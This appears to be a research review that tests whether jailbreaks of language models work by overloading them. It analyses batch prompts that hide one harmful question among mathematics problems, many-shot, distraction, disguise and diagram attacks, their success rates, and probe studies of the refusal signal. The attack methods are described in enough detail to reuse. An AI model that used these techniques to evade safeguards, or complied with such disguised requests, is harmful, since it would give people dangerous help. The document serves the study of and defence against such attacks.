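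The cause of the extra refusals is uncertain as well. A model might refuse because it has detected harm, because it cannot follow the task, or because 200,000 random tokens look suspicious. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. In the copying tests by Hong and colleagues, models also refused harmless tasks as the text grew longer.

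To attribute a change in refusals to a safety mechanism, researchers also need to test harmless tasks with the same padding. If refusals rise equally on harmful and harmless tasks, the model is not responding to harm. If the model refuses fewer harmful tasks but still does harmless ones well, the evidence for a specific failure of safety is much stronger.

The type and position of the padding affected competence too. GPT-4.1-nano did best with unrelated fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles on related subjects, then random tokens. It did worst with descriptions of other tasks, which fits the earlier finding that material resembling the answer is especially disruptive. Padding after the task lowered performance more than padding before it. In the haystack study too, long text between the request and the answer changed behaviour more than the same text placed before the request.

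### Many-shot attacks on newer models

Plain many-shot attacks still work on some small open models. In May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of up to 74.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rates for larger models were much lower, at about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples, and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for DeepSeek-V3 with 256. The main results do not include rates without any examples, so some of these requests might have succeeded anyway.

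All six models predate 2026. Results for the same model can also differ greatly between studies. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kim, Lee and colleagues measured rates near zero for most numbers of examples, while Shah and colleagues measured 45%. The teams used different requests, examples and judges. Kim's team also tried to remove requests that the model would have answered without any examples, while Shah's set included some.

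The evidence on models from 2026 is thin. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), of the security company Adversa AI, found in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that a handful of harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never succeeded on GPT-5.4. They did not try hundreds of examples. They made 50 attempts for each condition. If this result also comes from 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

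In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested resistance to jailbreaks more generally. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure of these four models. The results do not isolate the effect of many-shot prompts, and no published study appears to have tested hundreds of plain harmful examples on the strongest models of late 2026.

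## One harmful question among several harmless ones

Long prompts are a poor test of the overload hypothesis because their length, subject matter and examples tend to change together. Batch prompts can ask a model for many things at once and still be short. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) explains that developers use them to save money, because the model reads any shared instructions or examples once per batch instead of once per question.

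In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim and colleagues put an undisguised harmful question among several harmless ones. The whole prompt was only about 900 tokens long and had no example answers to imitate. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the hypothesis directly, although the prompts contained one other element that complicates the result.

### The experiment

In the main test, each prompt held one harmful question and 11 school mathematics problems. The harmful questions came from two public benchmarks, 100 from JailbreakBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. The test used three open models and three commercial ones, all set to choose the most probable word at each step. An attack counted as successful if at least two of three guard models (Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and BeaverDam) labelled the answer harmful. The guard models received the harmful question without the rest of the batch prompt,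 so the crowded format could not affect their labels.

The prompt also included instructions, some of which discouraged the model from refusing or adding warnings. To measure the effect of these instructions, the team gave them to four of the models with a single harmful question.

| Model | JailbreakBench, question alone | JailbreakBench, alone with the instructions | JailbreakBench, batch of 12 | StrongREJECT, batch of 12 |
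|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 3% | 55% | 71% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 1% | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | not tested | 82% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 1% | 52% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 66% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | not tested | 53% | 59% |

Attack success averaged 62% on JailbreakBench and 67% on StrongREJECT, compared with under 1% when the same questions were asked alone. The instructions alone raised the rate to 3% at most, so they cannot fully explain the increase.

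But Kim and colleagues did not test a batch without the instructions. Crowding may weaken refusal on its own, or it may only make models more willing to obey an instruction not to refuse. In the second case, the conflict of objectives that *Jailbroken* described would explain part of the effect. An instruction to leave out warnings looks suspicious beside a single harmful question but fairly innocent above a list of mathematics problems. The study therefore does not establish the fourth premise of the hypothesis, that ordinary text is enough.

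The results support the third premise, that refusal fails before competence does. Llama-3.1-8B solved 83% of mathematics problems given one at a time and 76% in batches of 12. Phi-4 went from 95% to 94%, and GPT-5.3-Chat improved from 96.6% to 97.2%. These models could handle 12 questions at once, so any overload must affect refusal in particular.

### Comparison with other attacks

The team also ran seven earlier attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B and JailbreakBench, the results were:

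| Prompt | Average tokens | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 12 questions | 906 | 55% |
| Long harmless text | 6,654 | 40% |
| 128 harmful examples | 5,606 | 0% |
| 128 harmless mathematics examples | 6,215 | 0% |
| 12 harmless mathematics examples | 1,402 | 0% |

The long text came from Shah and colleagues' method, and the rise from 2% to 40% is about as large as the one they measured on the same model. The gap between the batch and the long text was wider on StrongREJECT, with 71% for the batch and 30% for the long text. The result of zero for harmful examples is less reliable because other teams have reported widely different figures for many-shot attacks on this model.

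In the last row of the table, the examples came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the batch's harmless questions, but they included their answers. A prompt with 12 of them contains much the same concepts as the batch, and more text, yet the model never gave a harmful answer. If many concepts were enough to corrupt the signal of harm, these examples should have had some effect. Having several tasks still to do might be what matters.

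The instructions could also account for the difference. Kim and colleagues mention similar instructions in three of the rival attacks, but not in the long-context or many-shot ones. A fair comparison would use the same instructions in every prompt.

Batch prompts had the highest average success rate across the six models. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as computer code, came second, averaging 51% and 54% on the two benchmarks, and did better than batch prompts on Gemini. Batch prompts had their largest lead on GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where most of the older attacks, including the long-context attack, fell to nearly zero. Kim and colleagues write that the older attacks in general did so, but CodeChameleon still succeeded on 22% of JailbreakBench questions with GPT-5.3-Chat, and another attack on 34% with Claude.

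### Length, interference or dilution

The team then varied one part of the batch at a time. The table compares the observed attack success with what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

| Change to the prompt | Length | Random interference | Dilution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more than 12 harmless questions | Rise | Rise | Small rise | No rise |
| Plain text added to 12 questions | Rise | Rise | Rise, unless the model ignores the text | Slight fall |
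| Mixed question types in place of mathematics | No change | Probably a rise | Little change | Slight fall |
| Questions related to the harmful one | No change | Unclear | Fall, if they carry some signal of harm | Fall |
| A second harmful question in place of a harmless one | No change | Little change | Fall | Fall |

**Length** is the weakest explanation. When the team kept 12 questions and added irrelevant text until the prompt grew from 936 to 4,000 tokens, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 82% to 79%. Increasing the number of questions from 12 to 90 did not raise attack success either, in Qwen3-8B or in Llama-3.1-8B. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* also provides evidence against length, since most of the 15 leading models it tested still refused explicit harmful requests in long prompts. A control is missing here too, because the team padded a batch that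 already worked but did not pad a single harmful question, with the same instructions, to the length of a batch.

The **random interference** explanation has two problems. First, the error grows with the square root of the number of other active features, so 90 questions should do more damage than 12 if each brings in new features. Attack success instead rose steeply over the first few questions and then levelled off. Second, if a harm feature's normal strength is above the refusal threshold, an error that is equally likely to raise or lower its reading cannot push it below the threshold more than half the time. Yet 11 of the 12 attack success rates for batches in the main results are above 50%, so something must be pushing the reading down consistently.

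The tests of variety are broader evidence against overload, since they show no sign that a greater variety of concepts makes a batch more dangerous. With mathematics problems, attack success was 55% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on Qwen3-8B. With a mixture of question types, it was 51% and 72%. Even the unmixed mathematics batch contained many concepts, because each problem has its own small story. Puzzles about coin flips vary less because they follow a single pattern, and with them attack success was 57% and 75%. Each test used only 100 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, and the differences between question types may be due to chance.

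**Dilution** fits best, provided refusal depends on the average harmfulness of the prompt's questions and not of its tokens. A single harmful question is 100% of a prompt by itself, 20% of a batch of five, 8% of 12 and 1% of 90. Its share falls most with the first few added questions, which would explain why attack success levels off. Counting by question would also explain why padding did nothing, because plain text adds no questions.

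If this account is right, a second harmful question should make the model more likely to refuse, because it doubles the harmful share of a 12-question batch from 8% to 17% without changing the length or the total number of questions. On GPT-5.3-Chat, attack success fell from 52% with one harmful question to 9% with two and zero with three. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell less, from 55% to 45% and then 32%.

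A simpler possibility is that a model refuses the whole prompt as soon as it notices any harmful question, so a second one gives it another chance to notice. If those chances were independent, a rate of 52% with one harmful question would fall to 27% with two and 14% with three. GPT-5.3-Chat's rate fell well below that, so the questions probably reinforced each other. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed above it, which suggests that the model often noticed neither question or did not refuse the whole prompt.

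Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless questions on subjects close to that of the harmful one also reduced attack success, from 55% to 31% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 65% to 12% on Phi-4 and from 52% to 42% on GPT-5.3-Chat. This would be expected if a model averages harmfulness across the questions and scores harmless questions about dangerous subjects as slightly harmful. Guard models showed the same pattern more weakly. Shah and colleagues found the reverse in Llama-3.1-8B, but their unrelated text was web-page code rather than mathematics problems.

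A plain average cannot explain the effect of position. In batches of seven, moving the harmful question from first to last lowered attack success from 41% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 37% to 3% on Phi-4 and from 51% to 33% on GPT-5.3-Chat, although the questions were the same. If earlier questions corrupted the model's representation of the harmful one, the last position should have been the worst for safety, because attention draws only on earlier tokens. The results fit better with a model that gives more weight to what it read most recently. They also fit a gap in safety training, which is how Shah and colleagues explained a similar position effect in long prompts.

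### Where the signal fades

Kim and colleagues looked for the loss inside Llama-3.1-8B by training two probes at layer 17 to distinguish 520 harmful single prompts from 520 harmless ones. The first probe used the activation at the last token of the harmful question, and the second used the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. On single prompts held back for testing, the first was right 99.5% of the time and the second 100%.

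In batch prompts, the probe at the harmful question still gave a 91% probability of harm. The probe at the end of the prompt gave these values:

| Questions in the batch | Probability of harm at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 10 | 17% |

The model therefore detects the harm, but less and less of that information reaches the position where its answer begins. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the second premise, that crowding corrupts the representation of the harmful request itself.

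The first probe is a weaker test of that premise than it looks, because the harmful question may have come near the start of the batch, as it did in the main experiments. If so, nearly all the harmless questions came after it and could not have changed the activation that the probe read, however many there were. Putting the harmful question at the end of the batch would better test whether crowding corrupts that activation.

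As with the refusal direction, the second probe's low readings at the end of the prompt may be accurate for the prompt as a whole. The probe learned to judge prompts with a single request, and a prompt with nine mathematics problems and one harmful question is mostly harmless.

The refusal signal behaved similarly. The team extracted the refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues and measured

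refusal score = (r̂·h) / |h|,

where h is the activation at the last token, |h| is its length and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The score fell as the batch grew, and mathematics problems lowered it more than related questions did.

Dividing by the activation's length, |h|, makes the result ambiguous. Suppose an activation extends 3 units along the refusal direction and 4 units in other directions. Its length is 5 and its score is 0.6. If the other directions grow to 8 units while the refusal component stays at 3, the score drops to 0.35. Kim and colleagues call the fall dilution, but the score can fall either because the refusal component shrinks or because the other components grow. These changes may have much the same effect on the next layer, because models rescale each vector before the layer processes it. To tell them apart, researchers would need to report the refusal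 component and the activation's length separately.

When the model responded to the harmful question, it paid more attention to that question in successful attacks than in failed ones, the opposite of what diluted attention would suggest. Kim and colleagues conclude that the attack does not work by distracting the model. But complying may itself have raised the attention. The measurement also leaves out attention at the end of the prompt, before the answer starts, which is what matters for refusal.

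Reasoning before answering helped somewhat, reducing attack success on Qwen3-8B from 82% to 65%. In some cases, the model's written reasoning identified the question as unsafe and included the option of refusing, but the model still answered. These cases cannot be failures to detect harm, though Kim and colleagues do not report how often they occurred.

### A preference that shrinks

Kim and colleagues' second proposed mechanism concerns training. They gave four public reward models a batch prompt with three possible replies: one that refused everything, one that refused only the harmful question, and one that answered everything. As the number of harmless questions grew, the scoring advantage of the two safer replies shrank. Beyond a certain number, the reward models scored answering everything above refusing everything.

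That reversal is reasonable in itself, because refusing 11 mathematics problems is unhelpful. The shrinking advantage of the ideal reply, which refuses only the harmful question, is more worrying. Simple averaging could produce it. If a reward model's score for a reply is the average of its scores for the n answers in it, the scores for the harmless answers cancel and

advantage of the ideal reply = (score for refusing the harmful question − score for answering it) / n.

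A 6-point difference on one question would shrink to 0.5 points in a batch of 12. The reward model would detect the harm as well as before, but the harm would have little effect on the single score for the whole reply.

Kim and colleagues considered whether the unfamiliar format had simply confused the reward models. They argue against this because the advantage was larger when the harmful question came last or when there were two harmful questions, and chat models also refused more often in these cases. Averaging predicts the effect of a second harmful question, but not the effect of position.

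It is less clear that the shrinking preference caused the failures. A reward model affects a chat model only through the prompts used in its training. If those were nearly all single requests, the reward model's scores for batches had little influence, and the simpler explanation is that the chat models never learned to refuse in this format. The companies' own reward models are private, and the four substitutes are not very independent, since three build on Llama models and two come from the same Skywork series.

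Both versions attribute the failure to training, which is consistent with the finding that preference training on batch prompts reduced attack success to below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Such training would not have removed a fixed limit on capacity so easily.

### How far the results reach

The three guard models' majority vote agreed with GPT-5.3-Chat's verdict on 94% of answers. This check only compares automatic judges with each other, and GPT-5.3-Chat was also one of the models under test. Judging errors are unlikely to have caused a jump as large as the one from about 1% to more than 50%, but they could easily change individual figures by several percentage points.

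A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how much help an answer gives. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an AI industry consortium, notes that many answers fall between refusal and full compliance. It gives separate scores for how far an answer endorses a harmful aim and how far it helps someone achieve it. The examples Kim and colleagues published from the commercial models are short, and hard to assess because the details are masked. Some may have been too vague to be of much use.

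The tests of the commercial models date from April 11, 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists August 10, 2026 as the API shutdown date for GPT-5.3-Chat. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as still active, along with its successors Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Kim and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so those companies may have trained later models to resist it.

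### Separate requests on the same hardware

"Batching" also means processing requests from many users at the same time, which companies do to use their hardware efficiently. Each request keeps its own prompt, and no attention passes between requests, so one user's mathematics problem adds no load to another user's question. According to *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), one request's computations cannot affect another's in models without mixture-of-experts layers. These layers send each token to a few of several specialised sub-networks, and in some designs tokens from different requests compete for places in the same sub-network.

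Sharing hardware can still change an answer through rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. With three digits, 100 + 0.1 rounds to 100, and subtracting 100 leaves 0, but subtracting 100 from 100 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that the number of requests in a hardware batch changes how the processor splits up its sums. The resulting rounding differences can change which word a model picks, even when it always picks the most probable one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, a tiny early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

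Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether changing the hardware batch affects refusal. In three small models, it appeared to alter 0.51% of results on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had misread.

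A larger comparison of 15 models found that safety results were no more likely to change than other results. Where safety behaviour did change, it moved towards refusal in 159 cases and towards compliance in 81. The contents of the neighbouring requests had no detectable overall effect, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes found in that test, 28 were towards unsafe answers.

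Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases from the three small models. With standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Rounding therefore caused the changes in these cases, and it is unrelated to how many concepts a model must handle.

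## Attacks described as cognitive overload or distraction

Kim and colleagues left the harmful question in plain words, but most of the attacks that made overload a popular explanation do not. As well as loading the model with tasks or text, these attacks translate the request, reword it, hide it in an unusual format or tell the model to prioritise something else. Any of these changes could weaken refusal without exceeding the model's capacity, so a high success rate does not by itself show that overload made the attack work.

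### Working memory in people and in models

Working memory can hold only a small amount of information while a person is using it. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988, applies this limit to teaching. When a task demands more working memory than a person has, learning and reasoning suffer. The theory distinguishes three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and depends on how many elements a person must relate to one another and on what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from irrelevant or badly presented material. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning.

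Psychologists can measure cognitive load by giving people two tasks at once and watching performance on the second fall as the first gets harder. Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi adapted this method to language models in *Cognitive Overload Attack* (2024). They compare a model's context window and internal processing to working memory. In their account, an overloaded model has too little capacity left to apply its safety training, so it falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which takes less effort.

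Like the overload hypothesis in general, this analogy assumes that different tasks share a limited capacity. The tests of proactive interference partly support this assumption. The analogy also assumes that refusing uses that capacity. Cognitive load theory has no counterpart to this second assumption, because it is about learning, not about whether an overloaded person agrees to do harm.

"Effort" is also hard to define for a model. A standard transformer passes every token through the same layers, whether the task is easy or hard, so one task cannot use up the computation available to another. A model can also attend to any earlier token in its context, whereas a person cannot reread what they have lost from working memory. Upadhayay and colleagues also appeal to the two causes proposed in *Jailbroken*, conflicting objectives and mismatched generalization, neither of which requires a limit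 on capacity.

### Separating load from disguise

Testing an attack that combines load with a disguise requires two controls, one that keeps the disguise but removes most of the load, and one that keeps the load but states the request plainly. The table shows the attack success that three simple explanations predict.

| Prompt | Only load matters | Only disguise matters | Each needs the other |
|---|---|---|---|
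| Disguised request, little load | Low | High | Low |
| Plain request, heavy load | High | Low | Low |
| Disguised request, heavy load | High | High | High |

Most of the studies report only the last row, where all three explanations predict the same result.

### Language and wording

*Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these papers, tested 11 models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The team translated harmful requests into other languages, replaced their sensitive words, or turned the requests into puzzles that required reasoning from an outcome back to its cause. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

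In most of the models, translated requests succeeded more often the less the language's word order resembled that of English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to cognitive load, but safety training conducted mostly in English would have the same effect.

One of the study's comparisons comes close to testing a plain harmful request under load. The conversation began with a harmless exchange in another language, followed by the harmful question in English. The models refused in most cases. When an English exchange came before a harmful question in another language, attacks succeeded more often than with the foreign-language question alone. Switching languages may therefore have made the attack more effective than the foreign language alone did. However, the opening exchange also lengthened the prompt and introduced the subject of the request, which could also explain the increase.

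The results for wording are clearer evidence that the attacks work by disguising the request. Ordinary paraphrases did not generally make the attacks more successful, but replacing sensitive words with milder ones did, even though this adds hardly any load. The replacement can also change the meaning of a request, and if the new request is harmless, a harmless answer would still count as a successful attack.

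The reasoning puzzles had the largest effect on ChatGPT, raising the attack success rate from 0% to 88%. The rate rose from 0.2% to 44% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but only from 0% to 5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. If the puzzles worked by using up the model's capacity, the smaller model should have been more vulnerable. Xu and colleagues describe the puzzles as a competing objective. A better test of load would put an equally hard but harmless puzzle before a plainly worded harmful request.

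*InfoFlood* (2025) made requests linguistically complex and reported up to three times the success rate of earlier attacks on models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But the rewriting also changed the tense and framing of the request, added citations and stated an innocent purpose, and the attack kept revising failed prompts until one worked. To isolate the effect of complexity, the study would need to test equally complex prompts that left the harmful purpose obvious, with the same number of attempts.

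Simply putting a request in the past tense adds no load, but it can still reduce refusals. *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this attack, which comes from earlier work, on Llama-3-8B. The success rate rose from 6% to 43% when answers without refusal phrases counted as successes, but only from 1% to 6% when a chat model judged whether the answers were harmful. Xu and colleagues also used the refusal-phrase measure, so their results may greatly overstate the harm too.

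### Competing instructions

A distracting task also usually comes with an instruction to do it. *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) hid the harmful request as a side task within a complicated, unrelated main task, then told the model to drop the main task and concentrate on the side task. Across 50 requests, the best prompt for each model succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4, 67% with one version of GPT-3.5 and 70% with Llama-2-7B. Without the attack, all three rates were zero.

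Xiao and colleagues also removed each part of the attack in turn. These tests used a different model to write the prompts, so the starting rates are lower.

| Version of the attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34% | 34% |
| Without the concealing task | 2% | 34% |
| Without the instruction to change focus | 36% | 8% |

The attack seems to have worked on the two models for different reasons. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers just as often without the complicated task, so load cannot explain its failures. The instruction to change focus mattered much more, even though dropping the main task should reduce the load. The instruction may have helped partly by making the answers clearer, because without it the models tended to mix the harmful content into the surrounding story.

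The attack on Llama-2-7B needed the concealing task to work, but that task both added cognitive load and hid the request. Pairing an equally complicated task with a plainly stated request would help separate the two effects.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, varied the difficulty of the distracting task. They inserted an unrelated problem into a prompt, with an instruction that conflicted with the main task, and tested six models that write out their reasoning. For comparison, they used ordinary injected instructions with no problem to solve. They measured accuracy on the main task, not refusal. The table shows some of the results.

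| What the prompt adds | DeepSeek-R1, knowledge questions | Qwen3-8B, knowledge questions | DeepSeek-R1, tool use | Qwen3-8B, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 84% | 50% | 56% |
| Instruction only | under 1% | 2% | 46% | 55% |
| Simple arithmetic | under 1% | under 1% | 38% | 44% |
| Competition mathematics | under 1% | 3% | 22% | 43% |
| Competition programming | under 1% | 13% | 9% | 36% |

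On the knowledge questions, the conflicting instruction was enough to ruin performance, and harder problems did no more damage than easy ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that difficulty is not the main factor. The tool-use results give more support to overload as an explanation, since the instruction alone did little harm there and harder problems generally lowered accuracy further. But the harder problems also led to much longer outputs. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 350 tokens on the tool-use test without a distraction and about 4,000 with a programming problem.

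Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more resistant. Its accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 99% to 85–90%, depending on the distraction. This suggests that training on how to handle conflicting instructions could make a large difference, though Claude may also differ in capacity.

### Requests hidden in diagrams

Vision-language models process images as well as text, so a request can be presented as an image instead. In *StructBreak*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned harmful requests into diagrams of linked concepts and paired them with a harmless-looking instruction to analyse the diagram. They tested 100 requests on six models, with up to three attempts for each.

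| Form of the request | Average success | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 28% | 33% | 29% |
| Reworded | 52% | 38% | 55% |
| Reworded and shown as an image of text | 53% | 42% | 29% |
| Diagram | 92% | 95% | 82% |

The image of reworded text is a useful control because it hides the request in a picture without adding a complicated structure. Diagrams succeeded 39 percentage points more often than this control on average. But they also broke the request into pieces and moved the harmful purpose out of the written instruction, so they concealed the request better as well as adding more load. The comparison favours diagrams further because the team kept only those that had already worked on a test model, and all three test models were among the six targets.

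Luo and colleagues then simplified the diagrams. Moderate simplification made little difference, but the attack's success rate fell sharply when they cut the diagrams to a minimum. They interpret this as a threshold of complexity below which the diagrams no longer overload the model. The minimal diagrams might instead have made the harmful request easier to recognise, or left out too much of it for the model to give a harmful answer. Showing a complicated but harmless diagram beside a plainly written harmful request would test the effect of load without disguising the request.

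They also argue that models better at reading diagrams are more vulnerable. The differences are small (GPT-5 at 95% and GPT-4o at 93%, for example), but such a pattern would be evidence against the overload explanation, since a model that reads diagrams easily should have more capacity to spare. It would better fit the explanation that the attack disguises the request, because a model can answer a hidden request only if it can decode it.

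In two smaller open models, diagrams drew attention away from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which dilution could explain. The activations for the diagrams were also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, which might be because the models simply had not recognised the request as harmful.

### Raising the load in steps

Several of these studies vary the load in steps. This can reveal more about the effect of load than comparing a direct request with a full attack, as long as the disguise stays the same and each level gets the same number of attempts.

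Upadhayay and colleagues used six levels of load, each giving the model more unrelated tasks to complete before it answered. They first tried harmless requests, such as writing code to draw an owl or a unicorn. The drawings got worse as the load increased. Ratings of answers to 100 ordinary questions also fell, so the tasks impaired competence. However, both Gemini models failed to produce working drawing code as soon as the team disguised the request, before it added any other tasks.

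The attacks disguised the harmful question at every load level. The team started with the lowest load and increased it only after a failure, so the reported success rate could not fall as the load increased. If every attempt had a 30% chance of success regardless of load, the cumulative rate over six levels would be 30%, 51%, 66%, 76%, 83% and 88%. The attack also tried several paraphrases of each question.

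The table therefore separates successes at the lowest load from the total.

| Model | First set of 232 questions, lowest load | First set, any load | Second set of 100 questions, lowest load | Second set, any load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 213 | 232 | 58 | 97 |
| GPT-4 | 115 | 211 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62 | 215 | 0 | 92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31 | 195 | 11 | 93 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51 | 175 | 0 | 49 |

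Claude 3 Opus rarely needed more than the lowest load to give a harmful answer. The second set gives more support to overload, because three models gave no harmful answers at the lowest load, and two of them, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, gave none until the third level. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to produce such a sudden change, but the levels differed in the kinds of task as well as the number, so a particular task may have caused it. It is also unclear why GPT-4 answered half of the first set at the lowest load and none of the second.

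Two further results suggest that the disguise mattered. Llama Guard 2, a guard model that only had to label the prompts and not carry out their tasks, failed to identify them as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at spotting the hidden questions and resisted all six levels. The attack reached a 53% success rate on that model only after the team changed both the disguise and the tasks.

Dong and colleagues apparently left the harmful instruction in plain words. Before following it, the model had to look up meaningless strings in a table of random characters. On one set of requests, this raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 1% to 64%, according to the chat-model judge. On the other set, it never worked on Llama-2-7B.

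The experiments varied the size of the table and the number and length of the lookups separately. More lookups made the models less accurate at the lookup task and the attacks more successful. A larger table had little effect on accuracy, and attack success rose and fell without a clear trend. Refusal therefore weakened under the kind of load that made the task harder, as the overload hypothesis predicts.

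Two other results fit the hypothesis. Larger Qwen2.5 models generally needed more lookups before the attack worked well, whereas larger Claude 2.0 models needed fewer examples in many-shot attacks. Llama-3-8B also continued to follow harmless instructions well under load, so refusal failed before general competence did.

Other explanations remain. With more lookups, the model writes more text before its answer, which could weaken refusal as long reasoning does in studies of refusal dilution. The unusual format could also contribute, since two lookups were enough for a 100% success rate on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. A useful control would have the model write the same amount of easy text in the same format before it reached the harmful instruction.

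In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to running both of the controls that separate the effect of load from that of disguise. They split each harmful request into milder questions and showed these as images among unrelated questions. With three milder questions and nine unrelated ones, the attack succeeded on 44% to 64% of 750 requests across six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three versions of Qwen3-VL.

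On the open models, the attack consistently failed when the team left the harmful request whole among the unrelated questions, and it was also ineffective when they split the request without adding unrelated questions. Success rose quickly as they added unrelated questions and was highest with nine or 12, out of a maximum of 15. These results match the last column of the earlier table, in which load and disguise work only in combination.

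This is good evidence that the surrounding material contributed to the failure, but it does not show that the material used up a limited capacity. The unrelated questions could have made the harm harder to detect, especially since splitting the request had already made it less obvious. Choosing questions as different as possible from the request worked better than choosing them at random, much as mathematics problems had worked better than related questions in batch prompts. The images also contributed, since the attack was much less successful when all the questions were ordinary text.

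Harmful requests that were not split into parts often succeeded in Kim and colleagues' batches, but those prompts asked the model to answer every question. Chen, Xu and colleagues told the models to find and answer only the parts of the harmful request. This difference also suggests that having other tasks to complete may matter more than having other text to read, although the studies used different models and instructions too.

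### How the older attacks have aged

These success rates may be a poor guide to current models. The newest models tested in these studies date from 2025, and some older attacks were already much less effective by then. In tests by Luo and colleagues, an earlier attack that displays harmful text as an image succeeded on 92% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL-72B but only 38% of requests to GPT-5. Asking GPT-5 directly worked almost as often, on 33% of requests.

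Most of the older attacks in Kim and colleagues' comparison also failed on two newer commercial models, but no published study appears to have rerun the 2023 and 2024 overload attacks on the strongest models of late 2026. If those models do resist the attacks, the reason could be greater capacity or training to recognise these particular disguises.

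## What fails under load: recognising harm, refusing, or competence

When a model gives a harmful answer to a crowded prompt, it either failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and did not refuse. It must also have been competent enough to do the task. The overload hypothesis requires load to damage recognition or refusal while leaving competence mostly intact.

The remedy depends on what fails. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in code, a model needs more or better safety training data if an attack degrades its representation of harm. If the representation survives but the model does not act on it, the link between representation and behaviour needs repair. The researchers could not tell which had happened in their own tests. They withdrew their measurements of model internals, mainly because these rested on correlations and not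 on interventions.

### Does the model still recognise the harm?

In batch prompts, a probe still detected harm at the harmful question, but less and less of that signal reached the end of the prompt. Studies of other ways to weaken refusal have found a similar pattern.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the instruction. They also found that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

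Further training can also separate recognising harm from refusing. Even training on harmless data sometimes makes a model refuse less. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 further-trained versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in versions that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests had stayed in place. The shift was greater in versions that had become more compliant, and greatest for the requests they complied with.

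This closely resembles the result for batch prompts, even though these prompts were not crowded. A harm signal that is strong at the request and weak just before the answer is therefore not specific to overload. That last step seems vulnerable to several kinds of disturbance.

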